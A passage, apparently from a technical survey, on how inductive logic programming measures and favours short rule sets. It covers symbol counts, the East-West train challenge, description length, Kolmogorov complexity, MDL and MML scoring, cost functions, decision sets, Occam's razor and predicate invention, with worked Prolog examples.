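In the table, the helper never changes the longest clause or the number of variables, even where it cuts Sz from 96 to 24. Those two counts measure the hardest single clause, and the others measure the whole text. A further split of the great-grandparent program sets them against each other:

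```
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), grandparent(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
parent(A,B) :- father(A,B).
parent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

This program has four clauses, 10 literals and an Sz of 30, which makes it larger than the three-clause version, with 8 literals and an Sz of 24. But its longest clause has three literals instead of four, and no clause has more than three variables, so someone who reads one clause at a time might well call it simpler.

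Counting clauses and counting literals can also rank rule sets differently. The rule "f(A) holds if A is odd, greater than 3 and less than 8" is one clause with four literals. Only the integers 5 and 7 satisfy it, so it is equivalent to the two facts f(5) and f(7) together. The facts have more clauses than the rule (two instead of one) but fewer literals (two instead of four).

Sz is ambiguous for facts like these. Logic textbooks often treat the name of an individual as a function symbol with no arguments, which gives each of the two facts an Sz of 2. If names do not count, each has an Sz of 1. The family programs contain no names, so they do not show whether names count. The four memorised grandparent facts from the earlier example have a total Sz of 12 if names count and 4 if they do not. The correct four-clause program has an Sz of 36 either way.

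Unlike the literal count, Sz also depends on how many arguments each predicate has. The flat rule happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A) has three literals, and ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B) has two, but both have an Sz of 6. None of these counts measures running time. Cropper and Dumančić describe two programs for finding duplicates in a list, and the larger program is faster.

### The East-West Challenge

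In 1994 Donald Michie, Stephen Muggleton and two colleagues invited the "international computing community" to find the smallest Prolog program that would sort trains into eastbound and westbound. They took Michalski's ten trains and added ten more from a generator Muggleton wrote. The programs had to classify all twenty trains exactly as Theory X, a rule made up by a person, did. Turney's *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming* gives the size measure as the number of clauses plus the number of atoms (literals without their "not") plus the number of terms (here, the arguments). For most simple rules, this equals Sz, counting names of individuals, plus one for each clause.

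Turney approached the problem as one of buying information cheaply. The program first described each train by 1,199 yes-or-no features, such as "has a short closed car" or "has a U-shaped car in front of one with a peaked roof". Each feature had a price, equal to the size of the Prolog code needed to express it. A decision-tree learner then chose among the features, and a genetic algorithm adjusted how strongly the learner avoided each one, breeding 50 sets of preferences over 20 generations. It scored a tree by the total price of its tests plus a heavy penalty for errors. Turney translated the best tree into Prolog by hand. Split into two clauses, the program is:

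```
eastbound(A) :- has_car(A,B), short(B), closed(B).
eastbound(A) :- len1(A,4), has_load1(A,circle), has_car(A,B), u_shaped(B).
```

A train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, or if it has four cars, one of them U-shaped, and carries a circular load. Turney writes this rule as a single clause, with a semicolon for "or", so the condition has_car appears only once. A plain count gives 1 clause, 7 atoms and 10 terms, for a total of 18. Turney reports 19, and notes that the short definition of the measure leaves out some subtleties of the official one. The plain count for the two clauses above is 24, so notation affects the result at least as much as those subtleties do.

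Of 63 entries, 39 survived the checks. Bernhard Pfahringer won with a program of size 16, found by an efficient exhaustive search. Four entries tied for second place at 19, which was also the size of Theory X, and Michalski's own entry came in at 20. All of them classified the twenty trains correctly. Turney then compared the best entries with Theory X on 100 new trains:

| Entry | Size | Agreement with Theory X |
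|---|---|---|
| Pfahringer's winner | 16 | 80% |
| Turney | 19 | 90% |
| Three others of size 19 | 19 | 50% each |
| Two entries of size 20 | 20 | 47% and 52% |

The smallest program was therefore not the closest to the rule behind the data. Three programs exactly the same size as Theory X agreed with it no more often than expected by chance.

In another round of the contest, the organisers took five sets of ten trains and divided each set into east and west at random, so there was no pattern to find. Pfahringer still produced five programs with a total size of 74, or about 15 each, which is slightly smaller than the winning program for the real rule. Michie's own five programs totalled 114. A reader could understand one of these programs perfectly and still learn nothing about trains, because it describes a random division.

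### One word more

The point values in Turney's paper show how much size depends on the available vocabulary. The contest's background knowledge included the predicate short, so the condition short(C) counted as 2 points. The organisers supplied no predicate for a peaked roof, so a program had to express it as arg(5,C,peaked), meaning that the fifth entry in the car's description is "peaked". This counted as 4 points, although roofs are no harder to think about than lengths. The organisers also disqualified one of Turney's programs because its definition of append, a standard list operation, differed from the one in the contest rules.

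The same thing happens in the family programs. If parent is already in the background knowledge, its definition no longer counts and the grandparent program shrinks from 21 to 9. If the background also contains a predicate gp that means "grandparent", the program becomes grandparent(A,B) :- gp(A,B), with an Sz of 6. Any relation between two individuals can have a program of size 6 if a predicate with the same meaning is added to the background knowledge.

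A new word may be no help to the reader. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, discuss a pigeon that pecks at red things and yellow things. Two clauses describe its behaviour, with a total Sz of 8:

```
pecks(A) :- red(A).
pecks(A) :- yellow(A).
```

If we define "redow" as "red or yellow", the program becomes pecks(A) :- redow(A), and its Sz falls to 4. But the reader has to translate redow back into red and yellow before using the rule. If the program has to include the definition, the total rises to 12. A fair comparison of two rule sets therefore needs the same background vocabulary for both, and the size of a rule set should include any predicates the learner adds.

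Philosophers of science encountered this problem long before ILP. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite John Kemeny's 1953 comparison of the planetary systems of Tycho Brahe and Copernicus. How simple each system looks when written down depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Description length in bits

Counting symbols gives every symbol the same weight. Description length instead measures how many binary digits (bits) it takes to write the rule set in an agreed code. If a code has k equally likely symbols, naming one takes log₂ k bits. More generally, a symbol with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so common symbols take fewer bits than rare ones.

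Suppose a code has four predicates and four variables. Each symbol then takes 2 bits, so the description length is twice Sz, apart from a few bits to mark where clauses end. The two grandparent programs take 72 and 42 bits. With 64 predicates, each predicate symbol takes 6 bits, and the totals rise to 120 and 70. Rules with the same Sz can then differ in description length. The rule about happy Lego builders takes 24 bits and the first ancestor clause takes 20, because the Lego rule has more predicate symbols and fewer variables.

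Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn in *Evaluating Explanations* that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. They distinguish the number of entities in an explanation from its length in bits, given a background theory. Counting entities is cruder because a complicated entity counts the same as a simple one. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a neural network's internal activity as a short list of features from a large dictionary. Counting only the features on the list gives researchers no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. Measuring length in bits gave them a principled way to choose its size, because each feature takes more bits to identify as the dictionary grows.

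Measuring in bits also shows that the programs for the random trains do not compress the data. There are 252 ways to divide ten trains into two groups of five, so listing which trains go east takes about 8 bits. No practical code could fit a Prolog program of size 15 into 8 bits, so the program is longer than the facts it accounts for. The minimum description length principle turns this comparison into a rule for learning.

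### The shortest possible program

A description length depends on the code, and someone has to choose the code. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov proposed to allow every description that a computer can execute and to take the shortest. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops.

Lemeire and Buijsman illustrate Kolmogorov complexity with two strings of 1,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a very short program ("print 0001 250 times") produces it. The second has no pattern, so the shortest program has to contain the whole string, and the string's complexity is about 1,000 bits.

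The definition extends to classifiers. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) takes the complexity of a function to be the length of the shortest program that computes it, whatever form that program has. The four-clause grandparent program and the version with parent compute the same relation, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity. The measure captures how complex a concept is but gives no reason to prefer one way of writing it to another.

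Nor can anyone compute it in general. The obvious method is to run all programs from the shortest upwards and stop at the first that prints x. But some programs run forever, and as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains, no procedure can always tell which ones they are. A short argument rules out every other method as well:

1. Suppose some program computes K for any string, and that it is 10,000 bits long.
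2. Use it inside a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least one million bits.
3. The second program needs the first, a little extra code, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. It is not much more than 10,000 bits long.
4. So a program of about 10,000 bits prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

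The argument resembles the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that itself has only 57 letters. One can still compute an upper bound by running all short programs for a fixed time and keeping the shortest that has printed x by then. More time can lower the estimate but never raise it, and there is no general way to tell when it has reached the true value.

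Kolmogorov's definition also depends on the language. If one programming language can imitate another, the complexities of any string in the two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translating program. *The Limits of AI Explainability* treats this constant as negligible for sufficiently complex functions. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. It is not negligible for learned rule sets, because a rule set of 21 symbols takes perhaps a hundred bits and a translating program could easily be many times longer.

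### Judging explanations by Kolmogorov complexity

An explanation that reproduces a classifier's answer on every input is itself a program for that classifier, so it cannot be shorter than the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that depends on the choice of language. This limit holds even though Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) develops this kind of limit for generative AI. If the task is complex and the explanation must be short, either the system cannot perform well or the explanation cannot be completely faithful to it, and the paper recommends useful explanations that are not completely faithful. ILP usually gives up performance instead. The rules are the classifier, so they describe it exactly, but a short rule set for a complex task has to make mistakes.

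The shortest exact description may also be miserable to use. In a comic by Randall Munroe on xkcd, a man on the phone gives a visitor directions to his house. The visitor is to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. The man explains that he worries about giving people too many steps to remember, and so he puts directions "in minimal form". As a clause the directions are tiny:

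```
turn_left(J) :- left_road(J,R), not prime_highway(R),
                not president_street(R).
```

Its Sz is 9, the same as for the grandparent clause with two parent conditions. An ordinary list of twenty turns would be several times longer, but a driver could follow it without testing highway numbers for prime factors at every junction. Fürnkranz and colleagues use the comic as a counterexample to the idea that shorter descriptions are easier to understand.

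Lemeire and Buijsman do not ask for the shortest explanation. They use Kolmogorov complexity to decide which words an explanation should contain, and they want to exclude words like redow. They treat a concept as the set S of things it applies to. The concept is decomposable if S is the union of two different, non-empty sets S₁ and S₂ such that, up to a constant,

K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ | S₁)

where the last term is the length of the shortest program for S₂ when the shortest program for S₁ is already available. In words, describing the parts costs no more than describing the whole. Redow is decomposable because one can describe it only by describing red and describing yellow. "Square" is not, since dividing squares into large and small ones means adding a threshold that the original concept did not need. "Brightly coloured" also passes, although one could list the bright colours one by one,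 because brightness is a single number that one can measure directly.

The best explanation of a particular case uses the largest non-decomposable set that contains the case and lies within what the classifier accepts. If the pigeon pecks at everything red and has just pecked at something scarlet, the explanation is "red", because "scarlet" covers too little and "coloured" covers things the pigeon ignores. If it pecks at red and yellow things, the explanation for a red one is still "red", because "redow" (red or yellow) covers more but can be decomposed.

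These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but Lemeire and Buijsman argued for them without computing any of the complexities or testing readers. The qualification "up to a constant" is also a serious weakness for concepts as small as red and yellow, because the constant may be larger than the complexities themselves. The verdict also depends on what one can measure. Lemeire and Buijsman reject "something stimulating" as an explanation of the pecking, but grant that it becomes a good one for a researcher who can see that food, tickling and bright colours all trigger the same process in the pigeon's brain.

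In the family programs, a learner that knows only father and mother can define parent only as "father or mother", just as redow is "red or yellow". Parent therefore fails the test too, but people understand it easily because they already know the word.

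## Making a learner prefer short rule sets

Counting literals or clauses affects which rules a learner outputs only if the learner uses the count to choose between rule sets. It can try smaller rule sets first, use size to break ties, weigh size against errors, or reject any rule set above a fixed size. The same data can yield rule sets of very different lengths depending on the method the designer chooses.

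### Searching from the smallest upwards

Metagol tries rule sets in order of size and returns the first one that fits. As Cropper and Dumančić explain, it first looks for a single clause that accounts for all the examples. If there is none, it allows two clauses and one new helper predicate, then three clauses and two helpers, and so on. Every clause must follow a template that the user supplies, such as `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`, and Metagol fills in the predicates P, Q and R.

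In the family example with four positive pairs and one negative, one or two clauses are not enough. Metagol succeeds with three, which form the grandparent program with the parent helper, which Metagol names grandparent_1. The four clauses about mothers and fathers also fit the examples, but the search stops before reaching them.

Other systems measure program length differently. According to Cropper and colleagues, ILASP always finds the program with the fewest literals, while Metagol and a similar system called HEXMIL find the one with the fewest clauses. For the concept that is true of 5 and 7, a learner that minimises clauses returns the single rule "odd, greater than 3 and less than 8", but one that minimises literals returns the two memorised facts, unless its language bias forbids them.

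*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) describes how Popper, which measures size in literals, builds large rule sets from small ones. Popper generates candidates in order of size and saves any that cover at least one positive example and no negative ones. A solver then looks for the smallest union of saved candidates that covers all the positive examples. Suppose a grandparent clause may only chain two parental steps. Popper will save all four three-literal clauses, whose union has 12 literals, and then consider only rule sets of 11 literals or fewer. If it may define helper predicates, it can still find the seven-literal version that defines parent. Otherwise, it runs out of candidates and returns the 12-literal union.

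Popper does not save recursive candidates for this step, because two of them together can cover more examples than they do separately. In *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024) give an example with lists of numbers. One rule set accepts a list that starts with 1, so it covers [1,3]. Another accepts a list if it starts with 0 or if the rest of the list after its first element is accepted, so it covers [3,0]. Neither covers [3,1], but the two rule sets combined do.

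### Errors first, then size

With mislabelled data, the smallest rule set that fits perfectly may be long, or no rule set may fit perfectly. Many systems therefore rank rule sets by their number of errors, using the number of literals only to break ties. Cropper and Cerna use this ranking, and so does *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)*. Under it, a rule set with 1,000 literals and no errors ranks above one with two literals and a single error.

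Size then only breaks ties, and it does not protect against noise. In the example of four trains with one mislabeled, a learner that ranks rule sets this way still adds the clause that reproduces the wrong label.

Older systems let size and errors offset each other, but they scored one clause at a time. Aleph, which is based on Muggleton's system Progol, offers a score called compression. Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and colleagues (2021), in another survey with the title *Inductive logic programming at 30*, give it as

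P − N − L + 1

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the clause covers, and L is its number of literals. In the family example, the clause with two mother conditions covers one positive example and scores 1 − 0 − 3 + 1 = −1. If parent is already in the background knowledge, the clause with two parent conditions covers all four and scores 2. Aleph adds the best clause it finds to the rule set, removes the positive examples that the clause covers, and starts again. This is fast, but a sequence of clauses that were each the best at the time need not form the best rule set.

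### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, applies the same idea to the whole rule set. One chooses the rule set h that minimises

L(h) + L(E|h)

where L(h) is the length of h and L(E|h) is the length of the examples E once h is known. If h gets an example right, nothing more needs saying about it, so the second term consists of the exceptions. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues built a system called MaxSynth that uses the simplest version, which counts one unit for each literal and one for each training error. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to define L(E|h) for logical rules. Muggleton and two colleagues, for example, based it in 1992 on the complexity of proofs.

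Suppose rule set A has 6 literals and makes 5 errors, and rule set B has 14 literals and makes none. Then suppose that someone collects ten times as much data and both rule sets keep the same error rates:

| Rule set | Literals | Errors | Total | Errors with ten times the data | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | **11** | 50 | 56 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | **14** |

The learner returns A from the smaller data set and B from the larger one. With k times as much data, A's total is 6 + 5k, which exceeds B's total of 14 once k is above 1.6. Duplicating every example would therefore make the learner switch from A to B.

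If B was too long for a nurse to remember when there were 100 patients in the data, it is still too long when there are 1,000, because neither B nor the nurse has changed. MDL sets the length of a rule set by how much evidence supports the extra literals and doesn't account for the reader's abilities. A designer can give literals a higher weight than errors, as Hocquette and colleagues point out, but any fixed weight only changes how much data it takes for the longer rule set to score better.

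One experiment shows the same trade-off on a noise-free task about learning the rules of a game. MaxSynth returned a rule set with 5 literals that missed two positive examples, for a total of 7. Popper returned one with 11 literals and no errors, for a total of 11. The MDL criterion thus treated two real exceptions as if they were measurement errors. On new cases the short rule set was 75 per cent accurate and the long one 100 per cent. At the same error rates, MaxSynth would have switched to the long one with a little over three times the data.

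This tolerance helps when the data really are noisy. In another game, with 20 per cent of the training labels reassigned, MaxSynth scored 100 per cent on new cases, while Popper and Aleph scored 50 per cent. Across 42 tasks, many with added noise, MaxSynth did significantly better than Popper on 25 and significantly worse on 4.

With very little data, MDL may select the empty rule set. This set has no literals and misses every positive example, so its total equals the number of positive examples. In the family example, which has four positive pairs, the empty rule set totals 4, compared with 12 for the correct four-clause program and 7 for the version with parent. In a data set about a university department, the rule set with the fewest errors had 5 literals and covered 5 positive examples and 2 negative ones. Its total is 2 higher than the empty rule set's, because it removes 5 errors but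 adds 2 errors and 5 literals.

### Minimum message length

Counting one unit per literal treats all predicates alike and ignores how many things a rule would allow. Minimum message length (MML) is a related principle that starts from probabilities. The sender of a message first states a rule set h and then the examples E given h, and the total length in bits is

−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E|h)

P(h) is the prior probability of the rule set, before any examples are seen, and P(E|h) is the probability of the examples if the rule set is true. In *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma and colleagues work out both terms for logical rules. They give each rule set two probabilities, one for how often its positive predictions are right and one for how often its negative predictions are right.

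In their example, the possible cases are the numbers 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the rule is f(A) :- prime(A). The message has these parts:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| How the conditions divide into clauses | 0 |
| Which predicate the condition uses | 2 |
| How the variables are arranged | 0 |
| The two probabilities (0.88 and 0.86) | 6.5 |
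| How many of the examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes are examples | 2 |
| Which of those three are positive | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

Only 2 of the 17.5 bits describe the text of the rule. (The paper counts 16 background facts but lists 14, which would make this part 1.8 bits.) The number of bits needed for a predicate depends on how many background facts use it, so "even" needs fewer bits than "prime" because more of the numbers are even. Two rules with the same number of literals can therefore have different lengths, and the prior favours general predicates. The prior ignores whether a predicate is familiar to the reader, so readers with different knowledge would get the same rule.

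The part of the MML message that identifies the examples handles a case that MaxSynth's count cannot, in which all the training examples are positive. The clause "everything is f" then has one literal and makes no errors, so no useful rule can beat it on MaxSynth's count. Under MML, if 20 of 1,000 possible cases are examples, picking out those 20 from everything the clause allows takes about 138 bits, whereas a rule that covers only the 20 examples needs no bits for this part.

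To compare the two scores independently of any search method, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task and selected the best by each score. On 30 standard tasks, the selected programs did not differ significantly in accuracy on new cases, even when noise was added to the labels. MML did better when positive and negative examples were unbalanced, significantly so in 11 of 12 conditions. It also did better at all eight training set sizes, from 1 example to 500, with the largest gain (6.8 percentage points) at 1 example. The preference for general predicates helped only when there was a single example.

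They then built a learner that searches for rules with an approximate MML score. It beat the simpler count by 9.2 points on data with only positive examples and by 25.9 points on data with only negative ones, but did not differ significantly from it on the ordinary tasks. Unlike MaxSynth, it is not guaranteed to find the rule set that scores best on its own measure, and the user has to estimate in advance how reliable the rules will be.

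### Costs and limits that people set

Some learners let the user decide what counts as expensive. FastLAS accepts a scoring function from the user and finds a rule set that is optimal by it. Its developers have used this for access-control policies, where the score can reflect the needs of the application. *Inspire*, the system in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017), has a price list instead. Among its default prices are:

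- 1 for an ordinary condition and 2 for a negated one
- 1 for a third variable, the first two being free
- 2 for a variable that occurs more than twice
- 4 for introducing a first helper predicate

With these weights, the grandparent clause with two parent conditions scores 3, if parent is given. The absurd clause "A is a grandparent of B if no mother of A is on record" also scores 3, because it has a negated condition and a third variable. Under a plain literal count, the absurd clause was smaller. A designer who believes that readers struggle with negation could increase its weight further, and the learner would then prefer the good clause. Findings about readers could be used to set these weights, but someone first has to measure how much harder a negated condition is to understand than an ordinary one.

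A fixed limit on size is cruder but takes account of the reader more directly. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system meant to produce checklists that a doctor can remember and apply at the bedside without a calculator. Each checklist has at most m rules. Each rule is a yes-or-no statement worth one point, with a limited number of "and"s and "or"s, and a patient counts as high-risk above a certain number of points. A language model proposes the rules, and ordinary software tests them on patient data and rejects the weak or redundant ones.

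One of the resulting checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV₁, the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person:

1. FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15 per cent from its best in five years.
2. FEV₁ is 50 per cent or less.
3. FEV₁ is 30 per cent or less.
4. The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

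Two points mean high risk. Anyone who satisfies the third rule also satisfies the second, so an FEV₁ of 30 per cent or less is enough by itself. Although the checklist has only four equally weighted rules, a doctor would misread it by treating them as four separate warnings.

Such a limit stays the same as the data grow. If the learner in the earlier example could use at most ten literals, it would return A however many examples it had, and the 50 errors would be the trade-off for a rule set that people can remember. For AgentScore the loss in performance was small. Its mean AUROC over eight prediction tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for decision trees and 0.72 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.) Another method for learning checklists, which could only choose from ready-made features,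 had a mean AUROC of 0.62.

Eighteen clinicians compared AgentScore's checklists with those of FasterRisk, a method that can give different rules different numbers of points, including negative points. They judged AgentScore's easier to apply at the bedside in 71 per cent of comparisons. But they did not use the checklists on patients, and the two methods differ in how they assign points as well as in their rules, so the result does not show that a limit on size helps.

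### Decision sets

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, put several aspects of readability into one objective. A decision set is a collection of independent flat rules, each of which assigns a class, such as a diagnosis. The learner chooses from a large stock of candidate rules and maximises a weighted sum of seven terms. These reward:

- having few rules
- having few conditions in total
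- little overlap between rules for the same class
- little overlap between rules for different classes
- having at least one rule for every class
- few cases that a rule covers but classifies wrongly
- many cases that at least one rule classifies correctly

The overlap terms are the main difference from the other objectives. If two rules apply to the same patient but name different diagnoses, the reader needs some further principle to choose between them, and counting literals does not detect this problem. The term for classes discourages the learner from leaving out rare diseases, which it could otherwise ignore with little loss of accuracy.

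The objective still has MDL's weakness that, with fixed weights, more data make accuracy more important relative to brevity. The last two terms grow with the number of cases, while the first two do not. Keeping the same balance therefore requires adjusting the weights.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their decision sets on people, which few designers of such objectives have done. Participants saw either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list, a rival model in the form of a rule list. They answered multiple-choice questions about how the model would classify cases and described the classes in their own words. Those who saw the decision set were faster and more accurate at both tasks.

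This supports the objective as a whole but does not isolate the effect of size. A reader of a decision list has to keep track of hidden "otherwise" conditions, and to describe one class, must work out which cases the earlier rules have already removed. Decision sets avoid this even when they are no shorter. Measuring the effect of brevity would require varying the number of rules while keeping the format constant.

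### The work of finding a minimum

No algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, but a learner can find the smallest rule set in a finite collection of candidates by checking them all, provided that each check finishes. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With the predicates father and mother and three variables, there are 18 possible conditions, which form 153 different pairs. Choosing four pairs as the bodies of four clauses gives about 22 million rule sets, and with ten predicates there are nearly 11 trillion.

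It is also hard to choose the fewest clauses from a given list that together cover all the examples. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe their checklist problem as NP-hard too, and AgentScore does not guarantee finding the best checklist.

Exact systems keep the search manageable by discarding many candidates at once. ILASP starts by listing every permitted rule, which becomes impossible when there are too many. According to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), FastLAS computes a much smaller list that always contains at least one optimal solution, but this version of FastLAS does not support recursion or helper predicates. MaxSynth uses its score to rule out candidates. For instance, if a rule set covers only three positive examples,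 no version of it with extra conditions and more than three literals can be part of the best solution. On one noisy game task, this pruning cut the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136 and the learning time from 109 seconds to 2.

Proving that a rule set is the smallest can take longer than finding it, because the learner has to rule out every other rule set that might be better. On a task about the toxicity of Alzheimer's drugs, MaxSynth found the best rule set in 13 seconds but needed 48 to prove it was the best. On a noisy version of Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures built from pieces, it took 60 seconds to find the best rule set and a further 151 to prove it. A user who only wants a good short rule set can stop the search early and take the best one found so far.

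Guaranteeing an optimal program can still be worthwhile. In *Turning 30*, Cropper and colleagues report a comparison of ILASP, which guarantees an optimal program, and Inspire, which does not. Both systems used the same candidates and criteria, and ILASP's programs had a higher F1 score. This measure of accuracy combines the share of positive cases a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

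### Accuracy and comprehension as reasons for brevity

Researchers who prefer small rule sets usually cite Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two explanations. In machine learning, this can mean either that shorter rules predict better or that people understand them better, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

Blumer and colleagues gave the predictive claim a mathematical basis in 1987. The core of the argument is short:

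1. A learner chooses from a list of |H| rule sets, drawn up before it sees any data, and picks one that fits all m randomly drawn examples.
2. A bad rule set, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all cases, fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. The probability that any bad rule set on the list fits them all is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. This is below δ if m is at least (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

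There are fewer short rule sets than long ones, so a learner that restricts itself to short ones needs fewer examples. In a code with four predicates and four variables, the grandparent program takes 42 bits if it uses the predicate parent and 72 if it doesn't. Fewer than 2⁴³ rule sets have descriptions of 42 bits or less. A learner limited to these needs 328 examples to be 95 per cent sure that the rule set it chooses is wrong on at most a tenth of cases. With a limit of 72 bits, it needs 536.

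But the proof depends on how many rule sets are on the list, not on their length. A list of the same number of long, unreadable rule sets gives the same guarantee, as long as someone draws it up in advance. Short rule sets benefit only because limiting length is a convenient way to keep the list small.

In 1999, Pedro Domingos disputed the claim that simpler hypotheses predict better. As Hocquette and Cropper summarise his argument, he distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first is that if two hypotheses are equally accurate on new cases, the simpler one is better because simplicity is desirable in itself. Most researchers accept this. The second is that if two hypotheses make the same number of errors on the training data, the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new cases. Domingos held that this is generally false.

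Earlier work had suggested this. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1993 that, among decision trees that fit the training data, slightly larger ones often predicted better than the smallest. The same year, Schaffer argued that a preference for simple hypotheses is a bias like any other, which helps when the truth is simple and hurts otherwise. Esmeir and Markovitch replied to Domingos in 2007 with experiments that supported the second version for decision trees. Zahálka and Železný concluded in 2011 that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses a learner tries, and that complexity does not cause it. Their result fits the counting argument well.

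Most of these studies used learners that did not find the best hypothesis by their own criterion, so a poor result could have been the fault of the search. Hocquette and Cropper removed this problem by extending Popper to find provably optimal rule sets for seven different objectives. They tested them on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, games and the editing of text. Three of the objectives are the most relevant here:

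| Objective | Mean accuracy on new cases | Domains in which it ranked first, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 88% | 7 |
| Fewest errors, then fewest literals | 87% | 15 |
| Errors plus literals (MDL) | 83% | 10 |

Using size as a tie-breaker made little difference overall. It lowered accuracy by 4 points on the Alzheimer's tasks and raised it by 1 on Zendo. The effect was statistically significant on artificial data sets but not on real ones. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that people who invent a data set tend to base it on a simple rule, which favors a learner that looks for simple rules. The tie-breaker also helped with recursive rules, which are often compact. MDL did badly with fewer than ten positive examples, as expected from the arithmetic of the empty rule set, but was the best of the seven objectives with more than a hundred.

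Insisting on the smallest rule set does little to improve predictions on real data, so the argument for it has to be that people can understand it more easily. That argument is strongest when accuracy is equal. In a set of tasks about transforming lists of numbers, Popper without the tie-breaker returned longer rules that were exactly as accurate as those it found with it, because the extra conditions did not change what the rules covered. Hocquette and Cropper remark that the shorter versions may be easier to interpret, but they measured only accuracy.

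## Splitting rules into named parts

A learner can often shorten a rule set by defining a helper predicate, as Metagol does when it defines "parent" to learn "grandparent". ILP researchers call this predicate invention. A predicate counts as invented if the learned rule set defines it and the background knowledge does not. Muggleton and Wray Buntine introduced the idea in 1988, but many well-known systems, including Aleph, still cannot invent predicates. Systems that can do so use labels such as grandparent_1 or inv1 instead of meaningful names, so the shorter rule set contains a term the reader doesn't know.

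### When a helper saves space

The saving comes from reuse. Suppose the same k conditions occur together in n places. Replacing each group with one literal removes n(k − 1) literals, and defining the helper adds k + 1, one for its head and k for its body. The rule set therefore shrinks by

n(k − 1) − (k + 1)

literals. A helper that occurs only once always makes the rule set two literals longer. A pair of conditions has to recur four times before a helper saves anything, and a group of three has to recur three times.

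Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*, use this program of 20 literals as an example:

```
g(A) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B), s(A,B).
g(A) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B), t(A,B).
g(A) :- p(B), q(B,C), r(C), w(A,B).
g(A) :- p(A), q(B,A), r(A), z(A,B).
```

The helper aux1(A,B) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B) cuts the program to 18 literals. It fits the first three rules but not the last, where q's arguments are reversed. A more general helper, aux2(A,B,C) :- p(A), q(B,C), r(C), fits all four rules and cuts the program to 16 literals, but it needs a third argument. Sz, which also counts variables, is 48 for the original program, 46 with aux1 and 47 with aux2. So aux2 is better by literal count, but aux1 is better by Sz.

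"Parent" saves space in another way. It stands for either father or mother, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each such choice in a chain of relatives, so "parent" greatly shortens the great-grandparent program but doesn't shorten the grandfather program.

### The parity example

Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the largest savings with parity, the question of whether an even number of attributes are true. With five attributes, a flat rule set needs one rule for each of the 16 combinations with an even number of true attributes. One of them is parity :- x1, x2, not x3, not x4, not x5. With three invented predicates, eight rules are enough:

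```
parity     :- x1, not parity2345.
parity     :- not x1, parity2345.
parity2345 :- x2, not parity345.
parity2345 :- not x2, parity345.
parity345  :- x3, not parity45.
parity345  :- not x3, parity45.
parity45   :- x4, x5.
parity45   :- not x4, not x5.
```

A reader can apply these rules from the bottom up. Suppose x1, x3 and x4 are true and x2 and x5 are false. Only one of x4 and x5 is true, so parity45 is false. Since x3 is true and parity45 is false, parity345 is true. Since x2 is false, parity2345 is also true. Since x1 is true, parity is false, which is correct for three true attributes.

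The flat version has 96 literals and the structured one has 24. For r attributes, the flat version has 2ʳ⁻¹ rules of r + 1 literals each, and the structured one has 2(r − 1) rules of three literals each. With ten attributes, the flat version has 5,632 literals and the structured one has 54.

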